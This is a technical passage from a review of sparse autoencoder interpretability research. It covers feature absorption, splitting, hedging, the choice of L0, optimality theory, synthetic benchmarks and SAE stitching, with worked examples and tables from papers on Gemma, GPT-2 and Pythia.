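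That requirement also makes the measure conservative, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure stops working after layer 17. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changes at the word itself no longer affect that answer.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with no clear pattern across layers. The rate probably rises with sparsity for the same reason that letters split more often, and with width because a wider dictionary has room for more latents like the one for "short".

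### Absorption rates by width and sparsity

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, adapted the measure to work at every layer. This version calculates how much of the probe's direction comes from latents other than the main ones, without intervening on the model. It can count several absorbing latents at once.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the SAEBench thresholds on 36 dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In the widest TopK dictionaries, the absorption rate was 22 to 32 per cent when L0 was between 20 and 40. In TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160 or more, it never exceeded 2.4 per cent.

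ReLU dictionaries had absorption rates of at most 7.8 per cent, but this does not make them better detectors. When their L0 was below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's tokens. The missed tokens did not count as absorption because no other latent supplied the letter's direction on them.

Raising L0 reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, so it doesn't solve the problem. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' averages over the 26 letters for TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents.

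| L0 | How often the letter's latents fire when a narrower latent for that letter fires | Precision of the main latent | F1 of the main latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 91% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 640 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, the main latent for one letter rarely misses that letter's tokens, but it no longer identifies the letter because it fires on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters.

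Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorption always involves a parent and a child. In a narrow TopK dictionary, the main S latent missed 682 of the test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one latent for the letters "st" absorbed 306 of the 486. But that latent also fires on "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56 per cent of the tokens that activate it start with S. Across all the dictionaries, about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents start with another letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two categories, neither of which contains the other.

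They also support this by reporting that none of the 7,067 absorbing latents fires mainly where its parent latent fires. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it is partly true by definition, since absorption means that the parent latent does not fire where the absorbing one does. The tokens that start with other letters are better evidence, but they may have a simpler explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the latents for letters tend to respond to the letter anywhere near the start of a token, which would include "isStatic". If the model's own feature is "S near the start", "st" is closer to being its child than the 56 per cent suggests.

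### Feature sensitivity

The first-letter test requires researchers to choose a concept in advance. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) introduced a way to look for missed cases in any latent that fires often enough. They gave a language model 15 short passages on which a latent fires, and the model wrote ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a poor description cannot cause a low score.

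They applied this to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Most latents did well, but some with clear meanings had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

The new passages might have been bad imitations. To check, human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with examples that had activated it, without knowing which kind of passage they were judging. They rated 79 per cent of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples, and 83 per cent of passages that had activated the latent.

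Sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of SAE on two models, and in Gemma Scope it remained after they controlled for how often each latent fires. At a given width, sensitivity rose with L0.

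Absorption would produce these trends, but it may not be the only cause. Wide dictionaries also contain narrower latents, and it can be hard to tell from examples what these represent. One of the base64 latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary fires only on base64 that encodes ordinary text. A language model asked to imitate its examples might well produce random base64, on which the latent would correctly not fire. The human judges would probably not notice the difference either. A low score therefore shows that people cannot predict when the latent fires, but not whether the latent is flawed or they have misunderstood what it represents.

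The averages also leave out 51 per cent of the latents at the smaller width and 79 per cent at the larger one. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, as well as those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. The results therefore describe fairly common latents that need little context.

### Using a latent as a detector

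A latent that fires on harmful requests could be used to detect them, but if more specific latents have absorbed some cases, its failure to fire is poor evidence that a request is harmless. The misses fall on the specific cases that are common enough to have latents of their own. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that works on 95 per cent of them and fails on an arbitrary 5 per cent. A detector with this problem could have excellent average recall and still miss one kind of harmful request nearly every time.

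The usual way of labelling latents misses this problem. Researchers look for what the inputs that most strongly activate a latent have in common. The S latent's strongest examples all start with S, so the label seems right. The word "short" cannot appear among them, because the latent's activation on it is zero. A longer list, or a random sample of the latent's weaker activations, would still show only its precision. To measure recall, researchers need inputs chosen without reference to the latent, such as a labelled vocabulary.

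Adding the absorbing latents to the detector is possible but awkward. In Zhang and colleagues' widest TopK dictionary with an L0 of 40, each letter has about 79 absorbing latents, and the 26 most important account for only half of the absorbed tokens. Many also fire on words that start with other letters, so adding them causes false positives.

Removing absorption would not make the latents reliable either. Across all 36 dictionaries, absorption accounted for only 19 per cent of the tokens that a letter's latent missed. Some of the other missed tokens were Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the model itself represents only weakly. A probe is usually the better detector where labelled examples exist. SAEs are attractive because they may find concepts nobody has thought to label, but recall is hardest to check for those concepts.

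Absorption also matters for changing a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name the wrong letter by switching off the latent for the right letter and switching on another letter's latent. This changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption could explain some of these failures, since switching off a letter's latent has no effect on a word where it is already off.

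### Whether first letters are a special case

Spelling is an unusual test case because ordinary text seldom requires a model to know a word's first letter. A given word also always has the same first letter, so any latent for a particular word could absorb the first-letter feature. Few other general features are likely to have so many specific features that could absorb them, and absorption rates may be higher for first letters than for most concepts as a result.

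The cause of absorption isn't specific to spelling, because the L0 calculation applies to any pair of features where one almost never occurs without the other, as long as the model represents both and the dictionary has a latent for each. Karvonen and colleagues give the examples of "pig" and "mammal", and "red" and "colour".

Artificial data gives this some support. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features. About two-thirds of these belonged to hierarchies in which a child could occur only with its parent. They trained five types of SAE and tested each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. The best type had an average F1 of about 0.88, against 0.974 for probes. As with letters, a higher L0 improved recall and reduced precision. Absorption probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, and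 such a narrow dictionary also pushes latents to merge correlated features, an effect called feature hedging.

Some evidence also supports the earlier doubt about whether first letters are the model's own categories. Zhang and colleagues compared each letter with the most specific latent that covers most of its tokens. The two roughly coincided in only 5 per cent of cases. Some apparent errors may therefore come from the choice of category. This does not account for the original example, because "short" belongs to both "S near the start" and "starts with S".

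The evidence for semantic concepts is less direct. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of related concepts in GPT-2. Word lists such as weekdays and months often have their own latents, but in 60 per cent of cases that latent was not nested inside the latent for the broader group, such as "time". For random subsets of the same groups, the figure was 13 per cent. This failure is related to absorption but is not the same, because in most of the nested pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the broader latent still fired on the narrower concept.

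## Why sparse training produces splitting and absorption

The calculations for "algebra" and "short" compared finished dictionaries and found that splitting or absorption gave a lower loss. They did not show whether training would move a dictionary away from the correct latents if it already had them, or how far splitting would go if the dictionary kept growing. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) answers both questions for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

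Dorrell asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data. Most theories of SAEs instead concern whether an SAE finds features that are assumed to be in the data. Dorrell ignores the encoder and gives each input whichever latent activations minimise the loss. The results therefore describe the optimum of the training objective, which a real SAE may not reach.

### A condition on pairs of latents

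At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the dictionary can lower it. Dorrell considers changes that shift activity from one latent to another and derives a condition that rules out any saving. For two latents $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\min_{x:\,f_i(x)=0}\frac{f_j(x)}{\bar f_j}\;\le\;1-\cos(\mathbf d_i,\mathbf d_j)\;\le\;\max_{x:\,f_i(x)=0}\frac{f_j(x)}{\bar f_j}$$

Here $\mathbf d_i$ and $\mathbf d_j$ are the decoder directions, and $\bar f_j$ is the average activation of latent $j$ over all inputs, including those where it is zero. The minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which latent $i$ is off. The middle term is 0 if the two directions are the same, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The condition relates the angle between the directions to how much one latent varies while the other is off.

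The full condition covers all latents at once. Each input where latent $i$ is off gives one point, the rescaled activations of the other latents. The cosines between latent $i$ and the other latents, with their signs reversed, form another point, which must lie inside the convex hull of the input points (the smallest region without dents that contains them all).

Unrelated features easily meet the condition. Suppose a latent for French has an activation of 1 on 2 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest, whether or not a latent for tennis is active. While the tennis latent is off, the French latent ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 is 50 times its average. The condition then allows any value from 0 to 50, which covers every possible angle. Correlated features can also meet the condition, because it depends on the range of one latent while the other is off, not on how often they occur together. Dorrell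 trained two-latent dictionaries on three small artificial datasets, and the two features stayed separate only where the condition was met.

### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot coexist

Suppose a dictionary has a latent $i$ for dogs and a latent $j$ for labradors, and $j$ never fires without $i$. Both outer terms are then zero, so the condition requires a cosine of exactly 1, which would make the two latents identical. At any other angle, some small change lowers the loss, so no optimal dictionary contains this pair.

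Suppose the dog and labrador latents have perpendicular directions and each has an activation of 1 on a text about labradors, for a total of 2. If the dog latent's activation on such texts falls to 0.9 and the labrador latent's direction tilts to supply the missing 0.1, the reconstruction stays the same. The labrador latent's activation rises to $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}$, or about 1.005, but the total falls to 1.905. Moving half of the dog component gives a total of 1.62, and moving all of it gives 1.41, as in the algebra example. Every step lowers the L1 penalty, so training moves away from the correct dictionary and ends in absorption.

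If "labrador" sometimes fires alone, the same change would push the dog latent's activation below zero on those inputs, which an SAE doesn't allow. The SAE could add a small constant to the dog latent's activation on every input and subtract it through the decoder's offset, but this usually increases the training loss overall.

Therefore, only strict hierarchies are unstable in this way. For perpendicular directions, a single input on which "labrador" fires alone can satisfy the condition. The latent's activation on that input only has to reach its average over all inputs, which is tiny for a rare latent. Absorption in real models also occurs in looser hierarchies. The latent for "st" fires on "isStatic", which doesn't start with S, so separate latents for S and "st" would satisfy the pairwise condition. The condition therefore can't explain on its own why the S latent misses words like "start".

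Splitting and absorption both restore stability by making the latents mutually exclusive. A complete split leaves only latents for breeds, while absorption also leaves a "dog" latent for the dogs those latents don't cover. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as splitting with a remainder category. Mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular directions satisfy the condition as long as some inputs activate none of them. If at least half of all inputs activate none of them, the latents satisfy it whatever the angle between their directions.

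If the dictionary has no latent for "labrador", a second condition, on the reconstruction errors, implies that an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the model keeps the dog and labrador directions perpendicular. A strict hierarchy therefore distorts the dictionary whether or not the specific feature has a latent.

These results depend on the L1 penalty. With a fixed L0, lowering the dog latent from 1 to 0.9 does not increase sparsity, because both latents are still active. An SAE trained with a fixed L0 may therefore be able to keep both parent and child.

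### Why splitting continues as width grows

When two latents with different directions are active on an input, their contributions form two sides of a triangle, and the reconstruction is the third side. The third side is shorter than the other two combined, so a spare latent pointing along it could reconstruct the same vector with less total activation. Enough spare latents could do this for every such input.

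Dorrell shows that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, there is an optimum with one latent per ray. A ray is a half-line that starts at the decoder's offset, the constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Vectors on the same ray differ only in their distance from the offset, so one latent can represent them all. Vectors very close to the offset need no latent, because reconstructing them would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error.

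Splitting can stop if the data lie on few rays. When Dorrell applied a dictionary with 30 latents to points arranged as a cross in two dimensions, only four latents fired, one for each arm. Activations in a language model are unlikely to lie on so few rays. Suppose a model has only two features and their strengths vary independently. The activations that contain both features then fill a wedge between the two directions, which contains infinitely many rays. In a finite sample, almost every vector would lie on its own ray.

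This weakens one of the main arguments against a fixed list of features. We would expect endless splitting if features formed continuous families, but an L1 penalty also favours it in a model with exactly two features. Peng and colleagues' theorem identifies a unique smallest dictionary in this kind of case, where two features vary freely in strength. A researcher who keeps finding new latents by widening an L1 dictionary has therefore learned little about whether the model's own list of features is finite.

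Sparse training favors splitting even in real dictionaries, which are far from the limit, with millions of latents for billions of training vectors. An additional latent can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on any input exceeds a threshold set by the penalty weight, and a language model's activations almost certainly include such inputs at any practical dictionary width.

### The test on GPT-2 Small

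Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5 per cent of a sample of 65,000 tokens, which gives 14 million ordered pairs. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million. Dorrell found no violations in either set.

Violations appeared when Dorrell used the same SAE on text unlike its training data. In English text, one latent responds to foreign words such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia, it fires so widely that some ordinary grammar latents, including one for "as" and "like", never fire without it. A latent for stray spaces and a latent for islands and beaches never fire together in English prose, but on Python code the first becomes the parent of the second. Applying the SAE to other layers produced 146 violating pairs at layer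 4 and 22 at layer 6, but none at layers 7 and 9.

A dictionary can fail this test, but passing is easy. Each of the 3,700 latents fired at least 325 times in the sample, and one firing of a child without its parent can be enough to keep a pair from counting as strict. Finding no strict pairs is therefore consistent with the theory but only weak support for it. It is also no evidence that GPT-2 lacks hierarchies, because an optimal dictionary would contain no strict pairs even if the model had thousands of them.

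Dorrell acknowledges that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. They apply to the L1 objective without a particular encoder, and Dorrell tested them only on pairs and some larger groups of latents.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both the general and the specific feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied dictionaries with room for only one. They found that if the two features are correlated, the latent for one also takes in part of the other. They call this hedging, because the latent represents two features imperfectly instead of one feature well.

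Their simplest experiment used two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. In the hierarchical version, the parent feature occurred on 25 per cent of inputs, and the child feature occurred only on a fifth of those. A faithful latent would point only in the parent's direction, but the trained latent also had a component in the child's direction, about a quarter as large as its parent component.

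The reconstruction error explains this figure. The parent occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs and with the child on 5 per cent. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child on that 5 per cent, and the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the child adds a small error when the parent is alone but reduces the error when both are present, so the average falls to 0.038. At that angle, the child component is 0.24 times the parent component. This calculation assumes that the activation is the input's length along the latent's direction. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent and so never makes the latent fire more often.

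Hedging does not require a hierarchy. The table gives the results for each relation between the two features.

| How the second feature relates to the first | What the single latent learns |
|---|---|
| Independent of it | The first feature alone |
| Occurs only with it | The first feature plus part of the second |
| More likely when it is present | The same mixture under a weak L1 penalty, but the first feature alone under a strong one |
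| Less likely when it is present | The first feature minus part of the second |

In the last two cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features correctly, so the hedging came from having too few latents, not from the correlation alone.

The broad maths latent in the earlier example is also hedged. Because it has to represent algebra, geometry and calculus, its best direction is the maths feature plus a third of each branch, which has a cosine of only 0.87 with the maths feature itself. Neither the narrow dictionary nor the split one contains the model's maths direction, so a latent can be unfaithful even before it splits.

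To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. They also continued training a copy of each SAE without the new latents, so the added latents were the only difference. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents now represent, the old latents' decoder directions should change along the new latents' directions. The researchers measured this change and subtracted the amount expected along 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption changes when a parent latent fires, but not its decoder direction.

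They tested SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma. Hedging was much greater at widths of 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. In a separate example, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responds to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

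The measure doesn't distinguish contamination from ordinary splitting. If a broad latent covers several related topics and a new latent takes over one of them, the broad latent's direction will also shift. The experiment does show that the directions of latents depend on how many others there are, especially in narrow dictionaries. It also shows that no choice of width avoids both absorption and hedging, because narrower dictionaries have less absorption but more hedging.

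### The effect of a wrong L0

Similar mixing occurs when a dictionary has enough latents but too few can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per input (L0) across a batch, so L0 need not be a whole number.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature occurs on 40 per cent of inputs, so two are present on average, and one feature is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary even when it started there. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, they mixed in a negative amount of it. Negative correlations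 are common in language, since most topics exclude most others. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

The next experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present in an average input. At the correct L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures of features. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent. With five correct latents active, the SAE can represent only five of the 11 features. Mixed latents reduce its error by also approximating some of the others. The SAE's average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0.

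That comparison undermines a standard way of judging SAEs. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lowest error at each L0. At any L0 below the true one, they would choose a mixed dictionary over the correct one.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average cosine between decoder directions as an indirect sign of mixing. Latents that contain some of the same features point in similar directions, which raises this average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models, the average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also performed best near 200 on more than 100 probing tasks, in which a few latents have to detect a labelled property. Many public SAEs have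 an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The first-letter results are consistent with this, since the main latents in the widest TopK dictionaries had a higher F1 at an L0 of 160 than at 40 or 640.

The figure of 200 is not a reliable count of the features these models use per token. For one Gemma layer, the average cosine hardly changed over a wide range of L0 above 200, so the measure is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the right one. At another layer, it reached its minimum around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same model. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent.

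### Synthetic tests with known features

Dorrell's theory describes optimal dictionaries, but training may not find them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports an experiment that the mathematician Lionel Levine had specified in a research agenda. The experiment was meant to map when SAEs recover nested features and when they merge them.

The data contain 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight present on an average input. The features form 128 pairs, and the experiment varies the L1 penalty, the width of the dictionary, and the share of pairs in which one feature occurs only with the other. Plascencia counted a dictionary as a full recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and counted a merge if a latent was almost exactly a mixture of two features.

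None of the 200 SAEs trained to the specification produced either outcome, and neither did any of another 3,300 trained with a faster, more common method across all 165 combinations of settings. The 200 SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best match among the latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Nesting made little difference to it, as did doubling the training time in one setting.

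The number of active latents helps explain why reconstruction was so good. Between about 75 and 123 latents fired on an average input, more than the 64 dimensions of the data. With that many latents, an SAE can rebuild a vector without identifying the few features that produced it. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained are much sparser, with about 40 active latents in 768 dimensions, so they do not show the clearest symptom of the diffuse phase.

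The experiment shows that a theoretical optimum may be a poor guide to what training finds, but it doesn't show that real SAEs fail in this way. In the earlier toy model, which had four perpendicular features and four latents, absorption appeared exactly as predicted. It did not appear in this experiment, where features outnumber dimensions four to one. Plascencia lists several possible reasons, including the simple encoder, the large number of features and the path that training takes. The small effect of nesting is hard to interpret because nested children were much rarer than other features, and the experiment did not separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

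*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when sparse training favors a general latent over several specific ones. It uses "absorption" to mean that a shared family direction replaces specific latents, as when one latent for fruit replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. This is almost the reverse of the effect in the first-letter test, where a latent for "short" takes over from the more general latent for S.

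In their model, each child's direction is a shared vector of length 1 plus a vector of length $\alpha$ that is unique to that child. All these vectors are perpendicular. The SAE pays a cost $\lambda$ for each active latent. If $k$ children are present, the two options cost

$$\text{separate child latents: } \lambda k \qquad\qquad \text{one family latent: } \alpha^2 k + \lambda$$

The child latents reconstruct the input exactly, while the family latent misses the $k$ unique parts. The costs are equal when

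$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

and above this threshold the family latent is cheaper. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and three children present, for example, the threshold is 0.375.

The formula gives no threshold when only one child is present. The loss is then $\lambda$ with a child latent and $\alpha^2 + \lambda$ with the family latent, so the child latent gives a lower loss at any penalty, provided the dictionary has room for it. This may be the usual case for categories of words, since a single word rarely names two fruits. The formula predicts splitting in this case, which agrees with the maths example.

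Zhang and colleagues report that the threshold was accurate to within 15 per cent in all 30 of their synthetic settings. That check compares the same two costs on simulated inputs, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and in 12 of 16 settings they switched between child latents and a single family latent near the predicted threshold. The formula also covers only dictionaries made entirely of one kind or the other, while some of the trained SAEs kept both.

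Their evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or below, but the result was +0.41. They traced the failure to families having different numbers of children and developed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's directions match a family's general direction with how well they match its children's directions. On new word families, this measure had correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 with the estimated threshold in two layers, and random groupings of words did not reproduce these correlations. The dictionaries therefore reflect real word families. Support for the formula is weaker, because the researchers had to use family size in place of the number of children present at once.

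### Inferences about the model

An effect of sparse training is evidence about a model only if it would be less likely in a different kind of model. Splitting is mostly no less likely, as the maths example and Makelov and colleagues' two clouds of points showed. The lack of a general "dog" latent is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a general dog feature.

Researchers can learn more from absorption when they have labels. For "short", the evidence that Gemma used the S direction came from the probe and the intervention. The gap in the S latent's activity would not have been enough by itself.

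Varying the training settings can help distinguish hedging from absorption, because the two respond differently. In a wider dictionary, mixtures caused by hedging should weaken, while absorption should become more common. A latent that keeps its direction across widths, penalties and values of L0 is less likely to be a product of one setting. It could still reflect a bias common to all the settings, since L1 penalties and TopK rules both favor reconstructing an input with one latent instead of two.

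The theory can be tested on individual latents. If the labrador latent in a wide dictionary has absorbed "dog", its direction is a sum that includes a "dog" component, which should also appear in the latents for poodles and greyhounds. A method that looks for components shared by many latents should then be able to recover "dog", even if the dictionary has no latent for it.

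## Testing whether latents are complete and indivisible

A labrador latent that has absorbed "dog" combines a specific feature with the general one that always accompanies it. Sparse training can also combine independent features, such as a colour and a shape, which is called feature composition. Composites are hard to spot because "blue square" has a clear meaning even though it consists of two simpler features. Leask and colleagues introduced one test for composites and another for information missing from a dictionary.

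### Composites of colours and shapes

In the example of three colours and three shapes, every input has one colour and one shape, so nine combined latents can replace the six separate ones, with one latent active per input instead of two. As with "algebra", this cuts the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41 if the features' directions are perpendicular and have length 1.

With more attributes, such as size or texture, the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. For $a$ attributes with $v$ values each, there are $av$ features but $v^a$ combinations.

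| Attributes with three values each | One latent per feature | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 latents, 2 active | 9 latents, 1 active |
| 3 | 9 latents, 3 active | 27 latents, 1 active |
| 4 | 12 latents, 4 active | 81 latents, 1 active |
| 6 | 18 latents, 6 active | 729 latents, 1 active |

A dictionary could combine only some attributes. For example, joining six attributes with three values each into three pairs takes 27 latents instead of 18 and halves the number active. Small composites of common features therefore add few latents, but no practical dictionary could have a latent for every combination of many attributes.

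Composites also lose their advantage if their parts often occur alone. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the two. To describe a tree in a field, that person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been more efficient. This problem doesn't arise with the coloured shapes, because every shape has a colour.

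### Till's argument

*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Demian Till, 2024) gave an early argument that the L1 penalty encourages composite latents. Till considers an SAE with three latents and a model with three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in a fixed proportion, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE might use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, leaving none for feature 3.

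This lowers the loss only if the pair is common enough relative to feature 3. Suppose the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty weight. Giving the pair its own latent reduces the penalty by about $0.59\lambda$ each time the pair occurs. Each time feature 3 occurs, the SAE misses it, which adds 1 to the squared error but removes a penalty of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the composite lowers the loss once the pair is more than about 15 times as common as feature 3, ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes.

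A wider dictionary would have room for feature 3 but might still omit it. If features 1 and 2 vary in strength, the extra latents could instead represent the pair in different proportions. Composition can therefore make a dictionary less complete as well as less atomic.

Till applied this argument to the latents for "the" in different kinds of technical prose. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that such latents approximate fine-grained features of the model. Till thought it more likely that the model has separate features for "the", for mathematics and for topics such as topology, and that the SAE's latents are sums of these features. Till proposed a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which should barely affect reconstruction if the model's features are nearly perpendicular. A reader tried a version of this penalty on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction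 score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. The reader did not report whether the new latents were simpler in meaning.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument on the equivalent of two colours and two shapes. A tiny network compressed each input into two numbers. It represented the two colours as opposite directions, and the two shapes as opposite directions at right angles to the colours. SAEs trained on these numbers mostly learned combinations of a colour and a shape.

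They did so even more cleanly when colour and shape varied independently in strength. This is surprising because a single "blue square" latent fails in that case, but opposite directions let the composites work together. If red is the opposite of blue, adding some "red square" to "blue square" cancels part of the colour and leaves the shape. When strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the composites have an average L1 penalty of about 0.94, compared with 1 for the separate features. Till's proposed penalty didn't help, because the four composite directions are the original four rotated by 45 degrees, with the same angles between them.

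The toy model also shows how hard it is to identify the true features. In the version with fixed strengths, the only inputs were the four combinations of colour and shape, so nothing in the activations made colours and shapes more basic than their combinations. Anders later accepted a reader's objection that the SAEs in that version were not really learning composites. In another version, 75 per cent of inputs contained a colour or a shape alone, and some SAEs still learned composites. Separate features should have a lower L1 penalty in that version (about 0.63 rather than 0.77), so these SAEs had probably converged to a poor solution. Anders and colleagues expect composites to become less common with more colours and shapes, because each combination would be rarer.

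### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call SAE stitching. They used their eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice as wide as the one before, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add one latent's contribution to the output of another SAE. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the smaller dictionary's error on an input, $f$ the new latent's activation and $\mathbf{d}$ its decoder direction, with length 1. The squared error then changes by

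$$\|\mathbf{r} - f\mathbf{d}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

This is negative only if $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is greater than $f/2$, so adding the latent helps only when the smaller dictionary's reconstruction was missing more than half of the latent's contribution. Otherwise the stitched dictionary represents the same information twice and overshoots.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity to sort them into novel latents, which have no match in the smaller dictionary, and reconstruction latents, which do. They set the matching thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, at about the point where adding latents began to do more harm than good.

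The formula makes 0.7 a natural threshold. If the closest latent in the smaller dictionary has a cosine of $c$ with the new one, and no other latent contributes, it can account for a share $c^2$ of what the new latent adds, so more than half is missing when $c$ is below 0.71. Gemma's lower threshold would make sense if several latents in the smaller dictionary each supply part of the new one.

Bussmann and Leask added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one and reported the results in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the method.

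| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents at once reduced the error by almost 10 per cent. Novel latents made up 43 per cent of the larger dictionary, but only 6 per cent of latents were novel when Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same width. The threshold separating novel latents from reconstruction latents is a rough guide, because about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error.

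Reconstruction latents from the larger dictionary have to replace their counterparts in the smaller one, not be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. Most swaps slightly raised the error, but almost all lowered L0, so the larger dictionary represented similar information with fewer active latents. In some groups, several latents replaced one, which is ordinary splitting. In others, a latent from the larger dictionary was close to several from the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square".

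The novel latents are fairly good evidence that the small dictionary is incomplete. But a lower error does not always mean new information, because each added latent also raises L0, and any SAE can reduce its error by activating more latents. Bussmann and Leask built larger dictionaries by repeatedly adding novel latents and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But these dictionaries were much less sparse. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288.

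The latent for "make sure" is a more convincing example because the smaller dictionary's extra error occurs where that latent fires. On those inputs, the 768-latent dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere. The difference is 0.29 for the 1,536-latent dictionary, which contains the latent.

This result counts against Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that a small dictionary summarises the full set of features, because a summary should have a broad latent near each narrow one. It would count against a finite list of features only if new information kept appearing at every width. The reconstruction error of the GPT-2 dictionaries falls by 18 per cent in the first doubling and by 6 per cent in the last, without levelling off. But endless splitting would also reduce the error, so it doesn't show whether the widest dictionaries are still finding new features.

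### Meta-SAEs

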